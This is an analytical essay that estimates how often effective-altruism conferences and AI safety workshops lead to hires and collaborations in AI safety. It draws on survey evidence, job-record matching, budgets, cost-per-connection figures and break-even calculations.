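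CeMENT is more intensive than an EA conference, with groups of four or five people discussing each other's research with a senior economist. A small AI safety workshop with more suitable applicants than places would be a closer match, and a lottery would be easier to justify there. If 40 per cent of applicants would work in the field anyway and the workshop raised this to 55 per cent, about 340 applicants would be enough to detect the difference. That would take four or five workshops with 80 applicants each.

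### Randomising introductions

Organisers can also run an experiment without turning anyone away, by randomly choosing whom attendees meet. Campos and colleagues describe one that Boudreau and colleagues ran at Harvard Medical School, in which organisers randomly assigned people to small brainstorming sessions. Participants were 75 per cent more likely to apply for a grant with someone from the same room than with someone from another room.

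Randomisation matters because people tend to seek out those they would have worked with anyway. At the four conferences studied in *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021), pairs who later collaborated had spent 63 per cent more time together than other pairs. At two of them, the collaborators had also known each other significantly better before the conference.

Organisers of an AI safety event could list the useful introductions they can think of between employers and job-seekers, make a random half of them, and check a year later which pairs had led to hires. This would show whether introductions lead to jobs with particular employers, but not whether the job-seekers would have found equally good work elsewhere.

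### When attendees take jobs from non-attendees

Even a perfect randomised trial can overstate a conference's effect on hiring. Suppose 200 people are competing for ten AI safety jobs, and a lottery admits half of them to a conference. Without the conference, each half would get five jobs. With it, attendees get seven and non-attendees get three. The estimated effect would be four extra hires per 100 attendees, even though ten people are hired either way.

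The 2012 hurricane provides some evidence on this, because universities also use the political science meeting to interview job candidates. The share of candidates who found academic posts that year was the same as in the years before and after. Campos and colleagues note that people due to present may still have done worse, or some candidates may have ended up in less suitable jobs. AI safety organisations may differ if they create roles for promising people they meet. To find out, an evaluator would have to ask employers whether they had already planned to fill the post and who their second choice was.

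## Checking reports against actual hires and collaborations

No one appears to have published a study comparing the number of connections individual attendees reported with the jobs they later took. We therefore don't know whether someone who reports fifteen new connections is more likely to end up in an AI safety job than someone who reports four. Comparing whole conferences wouldn't settle this either, because nearly all average between eight and twelve connections per attendee.

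The closest evidence comes from the 2019 EA Survey, which asked respondents how many people in the movement they would feel comfortable asking for help or advice. The most common answer was none, but 61 per cent of the most engaged respondents had more than ten such contacts, compared with 14 per cent at the next level of engagement and under 2 per cent at lower levels. Much of this difference may arise because people who work at EA organisations constantly meet others in the movement through their jobs. The question also covered all contacts, including those made outside conferences.

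Evidence that conferences sometimes lead to jobs is easier to find. CEA collects stories from attendees, funders survey people who already work in the field, and public profiles show who holds which job.

### Stories from the 2024 conferences

CEA publishes some anonymized answers to its follow-up surveys. Seven of the published answers from its 2024 events concern AI safety or AI policy, and three of these come from the Bay Area conference on global catastrophic risks.

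In the clearest case, an attendee met the research manager of an AI safety fellowship, learned about the programme, applied and became a research fellow. This account covers every step from the conversation to the position, and the fellowship could confirm it from its own records. But the attendee might have found the fellowship anyway if it advertised widely, and if they hadn't, another applicant would probably have taken the place.

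Another attendee talked to people at AI safety organisations, applied for several jobs and was eventually offered the role of chief operating officer at a small organisation that helps build the field. The conference's contribution is harder to judge here, because someone who applies for several jobs may already have been planning to look for one. CEA reports only the offer, so we don't know whether the attendee accepted it.

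In the third story, an assistant professor of law met a state legislator, and the two are now working together to introduce a bill on AI liability, meaning who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. The professor also met someone from an AI policy think tank in Washington and later joined its board. A count of new jobs would miss both outcomes because the professor didn't change jobs. The value of the collaboration depends partly on what happens to the bill, which nobody could know a few months after the conference.

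The other four stories are about smaller or earlier steps. In London, someone assembling a team for an AI governance event found another member, and a think-tank employee got useful feedback on plans for a submission about the EU's AI Act. At EAGxAustin, a group of AI safety organisers met and held a larger meeting later that year. Another attendee heard about a chance to co-found an AI governance project and applied. They thought they were very unlikely to have heard of the role otherwise, but CEA doesn't report whether they got it.

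None of the three Bay Area stories includes an estimate of what would have happened without the conference. Two London stories from outside AI safety do, but one of the estimates is easy to misread. An attendee met a donor who later gave about $35,000 to the attendee's farmed-animal charity, and put the chance of meeting this donor otherwise at 5 per cent. The chance of raising $35,000 from someone else could have been much higher.

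We can't estimate from the published stories how often conferences lead to jobs. In those stories, two of the 820 people at the Bay Area conference (0.24 per cent) reported a fellowship or a job offer. But if the usual 5 to 10 per cent of attendees answered the follow-up, those two made up 2.4 to 4.9 per cent of the 41 to 82 respondents. Even the higher figure could be too low, because CEA chose the stories as illustrations and needed permission to print them. CEA could easily fix this by publishing how many people answered and how many reported each kind of outcome.

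### Surveys of people already in the field

An evaluator can also ask people who work in AI safety what led them there. This has some advantages over surveying attendees: it can pick up effects that took years, it reaches people who no longer go to conferences, and respondents don't have one particular conference in mind when they answer.

In late 2020 Open Philanthropy ran a survey like this, which CEA later cited as a reason for counting connections. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most respondents were doing or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-term future, including by reducing risks from advanced AI. Advisers in fields such as technical AI safety helped choose people whose careers they expected to be especially valuable. Of the 242 people invited, 217 (89 per cent) answered, even though Rose guesses that the questions took about three hours.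 Each respondent received $200 or had it donated to a non-profit.

Respondents first described what had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar background and ability. They then picked the four most important factors, which could be anything from a parent to a book. They saw a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion platforms only after answering these questions, and then rated how much each had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy gave 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", with matching negative scores for hindrances.

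Fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named CEA among their four factors before seeing the list, but CEA still ranked third among the organisations, people and works they named. Rose reports that once respondents had the list, CEA reached the top group of influences, with most of its points coming from EA Global and EAGx. An evaluator could therefore truthfully describe CEA's conferences either as a leading influence on people in the field or as something fewer than one in twelve of them mentioned without prompting.

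The list changed people's answers. Open Philanthropy came first or second among influences when respondents chose from the list, but 13th or 15th when they wrote their own answers. Respondents knew who was running the survey, and some may have credited Open Philanthropy for organisations it funded. In a sample of 50 responses, about a fifth of people chose a top influence from the list that was not among their original four, ahead of one that was. Rose suspects that when people are asked whether an organisation helped them, they sometimes answer whether they like it instead. But a list can also remind people of influences they had forgotten, so Rose recommends giving the different measures about equal weight.

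Conferences may also get too little credit. When Rose included individual people as a category, they received about 30 per cent of the credit for the largest influences, compared with 40 per cent for organisations. If Henrike took this survey, she might well name Tom but not the conference where she met him.

A second survey, in 2023, had 329 responses. Asya Bergal, who makes grants in this area at Coefficient Giving, reports the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Asked for their four most important influences, with no list to choose from, 38 respondents (12 per cent) named EA Global or EAGx. University groups came first with 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20 per cent. The answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. Bergal thinks people now more often discover AI safety directly instead of through effective altruism, so EA conferences may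 matter less for newcomers now.

Bergal also warns that the respondents weren't a representative sample. Her team found some of them through organisations that bring people into the field, and seeing the funder's name on the survey may have led people to think of projects the funder supports. Sixty per cent of respondents named at least one of those projects.

The 12 per cent figure is the share of people working in the field who credit conferences, not the chance that a conference will lead to a job. If F people work in the field, a share q of them credit conferences and A people attended at least once in the relevant years, the rate per attendee is qF/A. With 6,000 attendees, the rate would be 2 per cent if 1,000 people worked in the field and 1 per cent if 500 did. These totals are hypothetical, and even the correct ones would show only how often attendees credit conferences, not how often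 conferences led to jobs that people wouldn't otherwise have got.

### Small events in people's own accounts

Bergal asked nine people who work on or around AI safety how they got there. None of them named EA Global or an EAGx conference as one of their most important influences, but five credited a small workshop or retreat, or someone they had met at one.

Max Nadeau went to a retreat in the Bay Area in 2022 and met Tao Lin, who offered him a teaching assistant position at a machine-learning bootcamp run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Nadeau had planned to spend three days in the area but stayed for six weeks, and the teaching led to an internship at Redwood. While there, he got to know a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, who had offered him a job by the time he graduated. Adam Kaufman met Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, at a student retreat. Kaufman now works at Redwood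 and thinks that "talking to Buck in a hot tub once" probably made the difference to getting his job.

Nadeau's account shows the problem with counting connections more clearly than an average would. One contact led to his first position, and someone he met through that position led to a permanent job.

Bergal says she cherry-picked these accounts to some extent, so they don't overturn Rodriguez's finding that EAGx events were more cost-effective than retreats. Several of the small events were also for people already seriously considering work on AI or other catastrophic risks, so a retreat for members of a local EA group may be nothing like them. Still, if large conferences were the main route into AI safety, we might expect at least one of the nine to mention them.

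### Surveys of wider audiences

The EA Survey covers a much broader population. In 2024, respondents could select any number of factors that had most improved their ability to have an impact in the previous 12 months. Among those who selected at least one, 42.3 per cent chose personal contact with other people in the movement, 34.1 per cent 80,000 Hours and 22.9 per cent EA Global or EAGx. These options overlap, since someone who met a mentor at a conference could choose personal contact, the conference or both.

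EA Global and EAGx together were the most common source of valuable new contacts in the same survey, at 31.6 per cent. But 30.6 per cent of respondents said that none of the listed sources had led to such a contact, up from 19.0 per cent in 2022. The share naming EA Global fell from 26.2 to 20.1 per cent, and the share naming EAGx from 24.0 to 19.2 per cent. CEA's average connection count stayed high in 2024, so an evaluator using only that count would have missed this decline. Both findings can be true, because the EA Survey includes people who didn't attend a conference that year.

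In the 2022 user survey by 80,000 Hours, 59 per cent of respondents said that CEA had influenced their career plans. For CEA's individual programmes, 44 per cent called EA Global influential and 64 per cent said the same of the EA Forum. These programme figures probably cover only people who credited CEA, since the Forum's figure is higher than CEA's own. If so, about 26 per cent of all respondents (0.59 × 0.44) called EA Global influential. When asked what had influenced them most, 61 per cent chose 80,000 Hours and 7 per cent chose CEA, as one would expect in a survey of 80,000 Hours' own users.

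| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | 217 people, mostly in or near longtermist work | Four most important influences, no list | Under 8% named CEA |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | 329 people in or near work on catastrophic risks | Four most important influences, no list | 12% named EA Global or EAGx |
| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | Its users, all causes | Influences on career plans | Probably about 26% named EA Global |
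| EA Survey, 2024 | The wider movement, all causes | Largest influences in the past year, from a list | 22.9% chose EA Global or EAGx |
| EA Survey, 2024 | Highly engaged respondents only | Same | 35.7% chose EA Global or EAGx |

The two surveys with unprompted answers had the lowest results, though their respondents were also the closest to AI safety work. The 35.7 per cent in the last row is partly circular, because the EA Survey lists attending EA Global as an example of considerable engagement.

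Rose points out that Open Philanthropy's survey is mostly about success stories and captures very little about people who started towards this work and then turned away. Changing the wording can't fix this problem in surveys of people in the field. If 50 people credit a conference with their careers, we still don't know whether 500 or 5,000 others attended and got nothing from it.

Epidemiologists' standard way of dealing with this is a case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with similar people who don't by asking both groups about their past. (The Australian study of EAGx attendees has "case control" in its title, but it started from attendance and looked for later changes.) An evaluator could ask 100 people who got AI safety jobs and 100 unsuccessful applicants with similar experience whether they had been to a conference. Suppose 60 of the first group and 45 of the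 second had. The odds of having attended are 60/40 = 1.5 among those who got jobs and 45/55 = 0.82 among those who didn't, so the odds ratio is about 1.8. The study would at least include people who failed to get jobs, but keen people are more likely both to attend conferences and to get jobs, which could explain some or all of the difference.

### Matching participants to job records

CEA's count uses LinkedIn data rather than a survey. Li and colleagues include anyone who held a high-impact job in the current year and had engaged with a CEA programme in the previous three calendar years, even if only by clicking a newsletter link.

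The total rose from about 2,250 people in 2024 to about 2,700 in 2025. CEA lost access to the data in November 2025, so it estimated growth for the whole year by extending the trend from earlier months. The published total seems to include this estimate, since adding 20 per cent to 2,250 gives exactly 2,700.

Li and colleagues attribute a large majority of the increase to earlier participants who found new high-impact jobs. The other 30 per cent or so were professionals who already had such jobs when they first engaged with CEA. If the increase was 450 people, roughly 315 found new jobs and 135 had jobs that can't have come from CEA's programmes. This split covers only the increase. We don't know how many of the other 2,250 people already had their jobs when they first engaged with CEA, so the total shouldn't be read as 2,700 career changes.

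Even the 315 new jobs may have little to do with conferences. In 2025, about 14,500 people clicked a link in CEA's newsletter, while 2,943 attended EA Global. CEA doesn't say how many of the people with new jobs had attended a conference, or how many work on AI safety. If organisations in these fields hired 20 per cent more people that year, CEA's count could have grown by the same percentage without any help from CEA. Li and colleagues use the figure mainly to follow broad trends and don't claim that it shows causation.

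The criteria also miss some outcomes that CEA's events are meant to produce. The research fellow and the chief operating officer in the 2024 stories would probably count if their LinkedIn profiles were up to date. The law professor might not, because the count misses roles whose impact is hard to recognise from a job title. Li and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say they are still developing the measure.

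CEA could learn much more from the same data by using dates. LinkedIn profiles usually show when someone started a job, and CEA knows when each person first attended a conference. It could publish the share of first-time attendees interested in AI safety who started their first job in the field within one year and within two. That wouldn't show how many needed the conference to get hired, but it would be an actual hiring rate, which no one has published.

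### Events focused on AI

The published results from AI-focused events are mostly attendance figures, satisfaction scores and selected comments. One might expect better evidence from these events, since their organisers have fewer kinds of outcome to track.

CEA's Summit on Existential Security brings together researchers, funders and decision-makers who work on reducing existential risk, including risks from AI. It grew from 168 attendees in 2023 to 213 in 2024, and attendees' average likelihood to recommend it rose from 8.37 to 8.97. CEA has published no count of hires or joint projects alongside these figures. A hiring count might not suit this event because many attendees already have influential jobs. An evaluator would do better to look for new grants, shared projects and changes to research plans.

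The Curve is a conference for people with different views about AI. After the 2025 event, which had about 350 attendees, Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* collected short accounts from a few of them. Two themes were that people gained valuable insights and relationships, and that nobody could have predicted the details. This matters for follow-up surveys, because a fixed list of outcomes will miss benefits the organisers didn't think of. The accounts can't show how many of the 350 had a similar experience.

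FAR.AI's workshops have more measurable aims. *Past Events*, a page on its website, describes a May 2026 workshop on infrastructure for secure and verifiable AI that FAR.AI ran with the Center for AI Safety, partly to "spark concrete collaborations". FAR.AI doesn't appear to have published how many collaborations came from that workshop or from the larger Alignment Workshops.

FAR.AI could estimate how many collaborations a workshop led to from the names on published papers, without surveying anyone. The roughly 300 attendees of the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* form about 45,000 possible pairs, and matching each of them with the roughly 200 attendees of the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* gives about 60,000 mixed pairs for comparison. FAR.AI could exclude pairs who had already written together or who had both attended both workshops, then count new co-authorships in each group over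 the next two years. If 0.10 per cent of the San Diego pairs and 0.06 per cent of the mixed pairs wrote a paper together, the San Diego workshop may have led to about 18 new collaborations (0.0004 × 45,000).

Attendees of the same workshop are also more likely to live near each other and work on similar problems, which would inflate this estimate. FAR.AI could partly correct for that by checking how often each kind of pair had begun working together in the two years before the workshops. The method would miss collaborations that don't lead to papers, such as joint work on policy or security.

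### Linking connections to later jobs

CEA already has most of what it would need to test whether reported connections predict jobs. The survey has the connection counts, the conference app has the meetings, and public profiles have the jobs. The missing step is to join these records for each person, which CEA could do as follows:

1. When people register, ask for permission to link their conference records to later job information. Also ask about their current job, their experience and whether they are looking for work in AI safety.
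2. After the conference, record how many new connections and impactful connections they report, and let them name the most useful ones.
3. One and two years later, look up their jobs on LinkedIn, organisations' staff pages and lists of fellows. The person who decides which jobs count as AI safety should not see the connection counts.
4. Compare job-seekers with similar experience who reported different numbers of connections.
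5. For each person with a new job, check whether they met anyone from that employer at the conference.

The fourth step has to focus on job-seekers. A well-known researcher may make fifteen connections and stay happily in the same job, so including everyone could make connections look useless. For employers, the equivalent test is whether those who make more connections hire more attendees. Among job-seekers, it would be worth checking whether the number of impactful connections predicts jobs better than the total number does. If neither number predicts jobs, CEA should stop using them as evidence about careers. If either does, sociability could still be the reason, since outgoing people may make more connections and also interview better.

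The fifth step comes closer to showing how someone got their job. In Henrike's case, the app would show a meeting with Tom in June, she would name him in her survey as a useful contact, and her profile would show that she joined his organisation in January. CEA could then ask the hiring manager whether Tom's recommendation mattered.

Some matches will happen by chance, because the field is small and large employers send many people to conferences. Suppose 60 attendees get AI safety jobs within a year, and 15 of them had met someone from their new employer at the conference. If similar attendees met someone from the same employers 10 per cent of the time, we would expect six matches by chance, leaving nine to explain. Some of those nine may have arranged the meeting because they had already applied. Interviewing the 15 people about this would take a couple of days, and CEA would probably learn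 more from it than from counting another few thousand connections.

Job records also contain errors. If p is the true share of people with AI safety jobs, s is the share of those jobs that CEA finds and f is the share of other people whom it wrongly counts, the observed share is

sp + f(1 − p)

With s = 80 per cent and f = 2 per cent, a group with a true rate of 5 per cent would appear to have a rate of 5.9 per cent, and one with a true rate of 10 per cent would appear to have 9.8 per cent. The gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3.9, so errors like these make connections look less useful than they are. CEA could estimate s and f by asking a few hundred people directly about their jobs. Using several sources would also protect CEA against another loss of data.

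Sample size is a bigger constraint. If a third of the roughly 6,200 people who attend EA Global and EAGx in a year want to work in AI safety, and a third of those answer the survey, CEA would have connection counts for about 690 people a year. Telling a job rate of 5 per cent from one of 8 per cent would require 1,060 people per group, or roughly three years of conferences. The app's meeting records cover everyone who used it, including people who ignored the survey, so a test based on meetings with employers might need only about a year of conferences.

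Recording outcomes is easier when another organisation already keeps a register. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate at least 10 per cent of their income, has run a booth at EA Global where people can sign its pledge. Zach and Oscar, CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, report 151 full pledges and 205 trial pledges at EA Global and EAGx events in 2025. It is still unclear how many of these people would have pledged anyway, but each pledge has a name, date and place.

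AI safety employers could create something similar by asking on their application forms where the applicant first heard of the job and whether they had met any of the organisation's staff at an event in the past two years. Employers would then have answers from both rejected and successful applicants, which a case-control study needs.

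## Working out what a conference costs per result

The cost of a conference depends heavily on what the evaluator includes. Based on 2024 figures, one attendance at EA Global cost about $1,300 after ticket income, $2,000 with staff costs included, and perhaps $3,400 with attendees' own time and travel as well. These figures cover attendees from every cause area, because CEA doesn't publish separate costs for those interested in AI safety.

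### The London budget

CEA published this breakdown of its direct costs for EA Global in London in 2023, which about 1,500 people attended:

| Item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Catering | £739,680 | 38% |
| Venue | £532,918 | 27% |
| Audiovisual and video recording | £170,976 | 9% |
| Travel grants | £110,000 | 6% |
| Printing and signage | £106,658 | 5% |
| Production company | £98,810 | 5% |
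| Furniture hire | £33,611 | 2% |
| Other, such as Wi-Fi, the app and a speakers' reception | £161,317 | 8% |
| Total | £1,953,970 | 100% |

That is about £1,300 per attendee, or roughly $1,600 at the time. Venue and catering together cost £1.27 million, nearly two-thirds of the total. CEA suggests treating them as one item, because large venues recover much of the cost of the building through what they charge for food.

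Few venues can hold 1,500 people and have enough rooms for talks and meetings. CEA knew of about four in the Bay Area. Most large venues make organisers use the in-house caterer and spend a minimum amount, which was $540,000 for the Boston conference later in 2023. Dinner cost $65 a head, lunch $55 and a cup of tea $8. Hiring one laptop for a week cost about $1,000, as did one audiovisual technician for a day.

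The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) could only guess why venue prices were so high. Large buildings need many staff and often stand empty, so the events they host have to cover the cost of the idle days. Venues may also quote a low price for the rooms and charge more for catering, which customers ask about later. CEA also suspects a lack of competition, since the only large venue in a city can charge almost any price. Venues for 200 to 600 people are easier to find, and EAGx organisers often get cheap space at universities.

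Some low venue prices depend on the organisers' ties to a university. A commenter knew of an annual event at Harvard with over 1,000 people that cost far less than EA Global, but it paid the university's internal rate because a Harvard group helped to organise it. CEA got a reduced price at Berkeley in 2016, when one of its staff was a student there.

### Staff, time and travel

The London budget leaves out salaries, software and office space, which CEA said would add about 25 per cent. That brings the total to £2.44 million, or about £1,630 per attendee.

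Later figures from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) probably leave out staff costs as well. CEA reports that attendees contributed about $282,000 in 2023, or 4.7 per cent of costs, which implies total costs of $6 million. The direct costs of that year's Bay Area and London conferences came to about $4.4 million. Adding 25 per cent for staff would bring this to $5.5 million, leaving about $500,000 for the whole Boston conference, which is less than CEA expected to spend on food there.

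If the published cost excludes salaries, comparisons between years may be misleading. In 2024 CEA hired someone to do much of the work it had previously paid a production company for. The published cost would fall by the full amount CEA stopped paying the company, because it would not include the new employee's salary.

Other organisers count different costs. Hutton leaves out travel support and deducts the sales tax that the Australasian organisers claimed back. CEA's comparison of EAGx events with retreats included staff and organiser time, so its cost per connection isn't directly comparable with one based on EA Global's direct costs. The choice of what to include can change the result a lot. In a comment on the report by Li and colleagues, James Herbert of EA Netherlands put the cost per person completing its introductory course at about €149 for teaching and targeted adverts, or €471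 when he also included a branding agency and staff time spent on publicity.

None of these budgets includes attendees' time. According to *A reflection on EA Global London*, attendees always put far more hours into the event than its organisers do. If we assume that an average attendee spends 20 hours at the conference, that an hour is worth $50, and that travel and accommodation cost $400, this adds $1,400 to the cost of each attendance. The cost varies widely between people. A father of two wrote that losing a whole weekend mattered much more to him than $200 on the ticket price. An evaluator who adds travel should leave out any part that CEA's travel grants paid for, because the budget already includes those grants.

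Counting travel can change which venue looks cheapest. When people suggested holding EA Global outside the movement's main hubs, one commenter estimated the cost for 300 attendees who would otherwise have commuted from home. Twelve hours of travel each, at $100 an hour, would come to $360,000, and fares, hotels and meals at $1,000 per person would add $300,000. CEA would have to save more than $660,000 on the venue to lower the total cost to the movement.

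### Gross and net cost

The Centre for Effective Altruism puts its average gross cost for EA Global in 2024, meaning what it spent, at about $1,600 per attendee. It puts the net cost, after subtracting ticket income and attendees' donations, at about $1,300 per attendee. Attendees contributed about $675,000.

Net cost is the better figure for a donor deciding whether to fund the conferences, because it is the part donors have to cover. Gross cost is better for judging whether the events are worth running, since the venue uses the same resources whoever pays. Some ticket income may also be money that would otherwise have gone to other good causes. An attendee at the 2022 San Francisco conference thought people were more likely to pay for tickets from their donation budget than from money they would spend on treats such as wine and cheesecake.

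The manager of EA Global gave two reasons for charging less than the full cost: many of the people who benefit most are students or unemployed, and others, especially senior people, help others more than they benefit themselves. In the manager's made-up example, attending is worth $500 to the attendee and another $500 to the people they meet. A $700 ticket would keep that person away, even though their attendance is worth $1,000 in total.

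At $1,600 each, the 2,870 attendances in 2024 would have cost about $4.6 million. But the $675,000 from attendees was 16 per cent of costs, which implies a total of $4.2 million. The totals may differ because $1,600 is a simple average of the three conferences' costs per attendee. The Bay Area conference cost about $1,900 per attendee and had 820 attendees, while London cost much less per attendee and had about 1,400. A simple average gives both the same weight, so it overstates the cost of a typical attendance. The error would be about 8 per cent, which is smaller than the effect of including staff.

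### Cost per connection

Attendees reported about 27,000 new connections in 2024 and classed 11,500 of them as impactful. The table divides four versions of the cost by these totals. The last two rows use the 25 per cent for staff and other indirect costs and the assumed $1,400 for time and travel.

| What the cost includes | Per attendance | Total | Per connection | Per impactful connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
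| Direct costs, net of attendees' contributions | $1,300 | $3.7 million | $140 | $320 |
| Gross direct costs | $1,600 | $4.6 million | $170 | $400 |
| Gross costs with staff and other indirect costs | $2,000 | $5.7 million | $210 | $500 |
| The same, plus attendees' time and travel | $3,400 | $9.8 million | $360 | $850 |

Counting only the connections that wouldn't have happened otherwise raises the cost per connection. In 2022 a member of the EA Global team was very confident that fewer than half of the connections would have happened without the events, but had no data. If a fifth would have happened anyway, the gross cost per additional connection is about $210, and if half would have, it is $340.

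Regional conferences cost much less per connection. Herbert reports that EAGxAmsterdam cost €387 per attendee in 2025, or about €39 per connection. The EAGxCambridge organisers estimated £53, or $67 at the time. In *EAGxNYC Retrospective*, the organisers call their cost per connection high and blame it almost entirely on renting a venue in New York at short notice. If the conference cost $500,000, the top of the range CEA gave for EAGx events in 2023, each of its 5,400 connections cost about $93.

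These differences come almost entirely from the cost per person, because attendees report about ten connections at nearly every conference. A low cost per connection therefore mostly means that the organisers found a cheap venue. EA Global could still be better value if a larger share of its attendees can offer someone a job, but cost per connection wouldn't reflect that.

### The cost of one more attendee

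Average cost is total cost divided by attendance. *Marginal cost* is how much the total rises when one more person comes. If a conference has fixed costs F and spends v on each attendee, then

average cost = F / N + v, and marginal cost = v

where N is the number of attendees. With fixed costs of $1 million and $300 per person, the average is $1,300 for 1,000 people and $967 for 1,500. The marginal cost is $300 in both cases.

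A conference's costs rise in steps as attendance grows. CEA expected to spend about $550,000 on food and drink in Boston in 2023, just above the $540,000 minimum. An extra attendee's meals would have cost CEA nothing below that minimum, but $175 for one dinner and two lunches above it. Once the building is full, one more attendee could force a move to a much more expensive building.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) acknowledges that marginal costs vary but doesn't give a figure. It has heard that some of the people it most wants at EA Global don't apply because they doubt they are worth the money. If they are thinking of the average cost of $1,600, they are probably overestimating how much CEA would save if they stayed home.

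Li and colleagues report that 649 more people attended EA Global in 2025 than in 2024, while the costs of the group of programmes that includes EA Global rose by 3 per cent. If EA Global's own costs rose by 3 per cent from $4.6 million, a rough estimate of the marginal cost is $210 per additional person. That is probably too low, because the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was also finding savings, which would have offset part of the cost of growth. In its 2026 progress report, CEA says it still needs better evaluation to work out its marginal return on investment.

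### How many hires would cover the cost

In 2023 a commenter asked whether there was a price at which CEA would no longer think EA Global worth running. An evaluator can calculate how many counterfactual hires the conferences need to break even by dividing their total cost by an assumed value per hire. If each hire is worth $100,000, a gross cost of $4.6 million requires 46 hires, or 1.6 per cent of the 2,870 attendances.

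| Assumed value of a counterfactual hire | Hires needed, gross direct costs | With staff and other indirect costs | With attendees' time and travel too |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 92 (3.2%) | 115 (4.0%) | 195 (6.8%) |
| $100,000 | 46 (1.6%) | 57 (2.0%) | 98 (3.4%) |
| $250,000 | 18 (0.6%) | 23 (0.8%) | 39 (1.4%) |
| $500,000 | 9 (0.3%) | 11 (0.4%) | 20 (0.7%) |
| $1 million | 5 (0.2%) | 6 (0.2%) | 10 (0.3%) |

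The assumed value of a hire matters more than the choice of costs. It should be what the hire adds after subtracting their salary, the value of what they would have done otherwise, and what the employer's second choice would have contributed. An employer might value a good researcher at $500,000 but gain only $50,000 by hiring them instead of the runner-up.

The evaluator also has to find more than 46 hires if some would have happened without the conference. If c is the share that would have, the number needed is C / (V(1 − c)), which doubles to 92 when c is 50 per cent. Hires that the conference only brings forward count for even less. Suppose a hire is worth $100,000 over three years and the London conference got Henrike her job two months sooner. Her case is then worth about $5,600, and CEA would need more than 800 such cases to cover the cost.

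For AI safety alone, the result depends on how much of the cost the evaluator assigns to the field. If a third of attendances were by people who wanted to work in AI safety, and their hires had to justify the whole cost, about 4.8 per cent of those attendances would need to lead to a counterfactual hire. If their hires had to justify only a third of the cost, the figure would still be 1.6 per cent. The higher figure sets too high a bar for the conferences, because people in other fields also get jobs and funding through them. But a funder who cares only about AI safety and pays most of the cost would be right to use a figure close to 4.8 per cent.

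The 2024 evidence is too limited to establish whether EA Global reached 1.6 per cent. Stories from that year's Bay Area conference, collected by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), include an AI safety fellowship and a job offer, which are consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.24 to 4.9 per cent. If a hire is worth $100,000, the conference could therefore have fallen well short of breaking even or done much better. If a hire is worth $1 million, those two people alone would have covered the conference's cost, which CEA puts at under $1.5 million, provided that neither would have found equally good work without attending.

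The same method works for admitting one more person. If that costs $300, and a hire that would not otherwise have happened is worth $100,000, admitting them is worthwhile if it has at least a 0.3 per cent chance of leading to such a hire. A conference that barely breaks even overall could therefore still gain from admitting more people, as long as there is room for them.

### Why the cheapest connections aren't always the best buy

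CEA's statistics suggest that virtual conferences produce about half as many connections per person as in-person ones, at far less than half the cost per person. At about $65 per person (the middle of CEA's range for its 2022 virtual conference) and 4.7 connections per person, each connection costs about $14, compared with $170 at EA Global.

CEA couldn't get twelve times as many connections by moving its whole budget online, because there aren't enough interested people. Spending $4.6 million at $65 per person would require about 70,000 attendances, whereas Li and colleagues count 2,630 different people at CEA's virtual events in 2025.

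For a person who could attend either kind of event, it makes more sense to compare the extra cost with the extra connections. Meeting in person costs about $1,535 more and produces about 4.7 more connections, so each additional connection costs roughly $330. The in-person event is the better choice if a connection is worth $500, even though its average cost per connection is twelve times as high, but the virtual event is better if a connection is worth $200.

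That still assumes connections made online are as useful as those made in person. CEA declines to optimise for connections per dollar alone, partly because the manager of EA Global suspects virtual events lead to fewer big career changes. CEA's review of a virtual conference in June 2020 gives this mixed support. The event did well at changing attendees' minds, especially first-time attendees', but fewer people made important connections than in London the year before. Neither result shows how many people changed jobs.

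A pub evening would also do well on this ratio. One commenter estimated that $2,000 would hire a pub in central London for about 100 people, or $20 each, and bet that those people would get more than 1 per cent of the benefit of EA Global. If an evening offers a tenth as much time to talk as the conference and produces one connection per person, each connection costs $20. A member of CEA's events team agreed that such evenings were worth running, but argued that speakers and attendees will travel for a large event when they wouldn't for a small one. The pub is cheap partly because everyone already lives nearby, but someone looking for work needs to meet a wide range of people.

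The Center for AI Safety's estimates for two events at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS show the same problem in AI safety itself. The Center measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years, which give more weight to more valuable research. A social event cost $5,200 and produced an estimated 150 such years, while a workshop cost $110,000 and produced an estimated 360. The social event produced nearly nine times as much per dollar, but the workshop produced more than twice as much in total. For a funder who could support only one, the choice depends on whether the additional 210 years are worth the additional $104,800, or about $500 each. The benefit figures come from a model, not from a count of what attendees went on to do.

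### Contacts worth $5 million

In 2022, after someone complained that the San Francisco conference was extravagant, an EA Global team member gave two examples of how much organisations valued these events. Reportedly, an EAGxBoston attendee who worked at an EA-aligned organisation would probably have given up $5 million in donations to keep their new contacts. A second organisation had valued its connections from EA Global and EAGx events at $1.25 million or more.

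If the first statement is literally true, the conference was worth more than it cost. EAGxBoston had 935 attendees, so $5 million is about $5,300 per attendee, even if nobody else gained anything. EAGx events have direct costs of $300 to $900 per person. If the speaker overstated the value tenfold, it is about $530 per attendee, which is within that range and might or might not cover the cost of the conference.

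The statement was about a hypothetical trade, and the staff member had heard it second-hand. They didn't know who the speaker was but guessed that the person worked on long-term or existential risks. Nobody was offering the trade, so the speaker could name a large sum without consequence. The complainant also pointed out that an organisation short of good staff may put a higher dollar value on a contact than one short of money. The same contacts could be "worth" $5 million to one organisation and $50,000 to another.

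The second figure may be the same claim as Charity Entrepreneurship's published valuation of five co-founders at $250,000 each. It matches that valuation exactly and came from an organisation working on global health and development.

To use the $5 million in a calculation, an evaluator would have to ask the speaker which contacts they meant and what had come of them. If one contact led to a hire, the employer could say whom it would have hired instead and how much it would have paid a recruiter to find someone as good. The evaluator would also need to check whether the contacts themselves had claimed the same benefit. Finally, the evaluator would need to ask a random sample of attendees the same question, because otherwise the calculation would include the person who said $5 million but omit everyone who would have reported no benefit.

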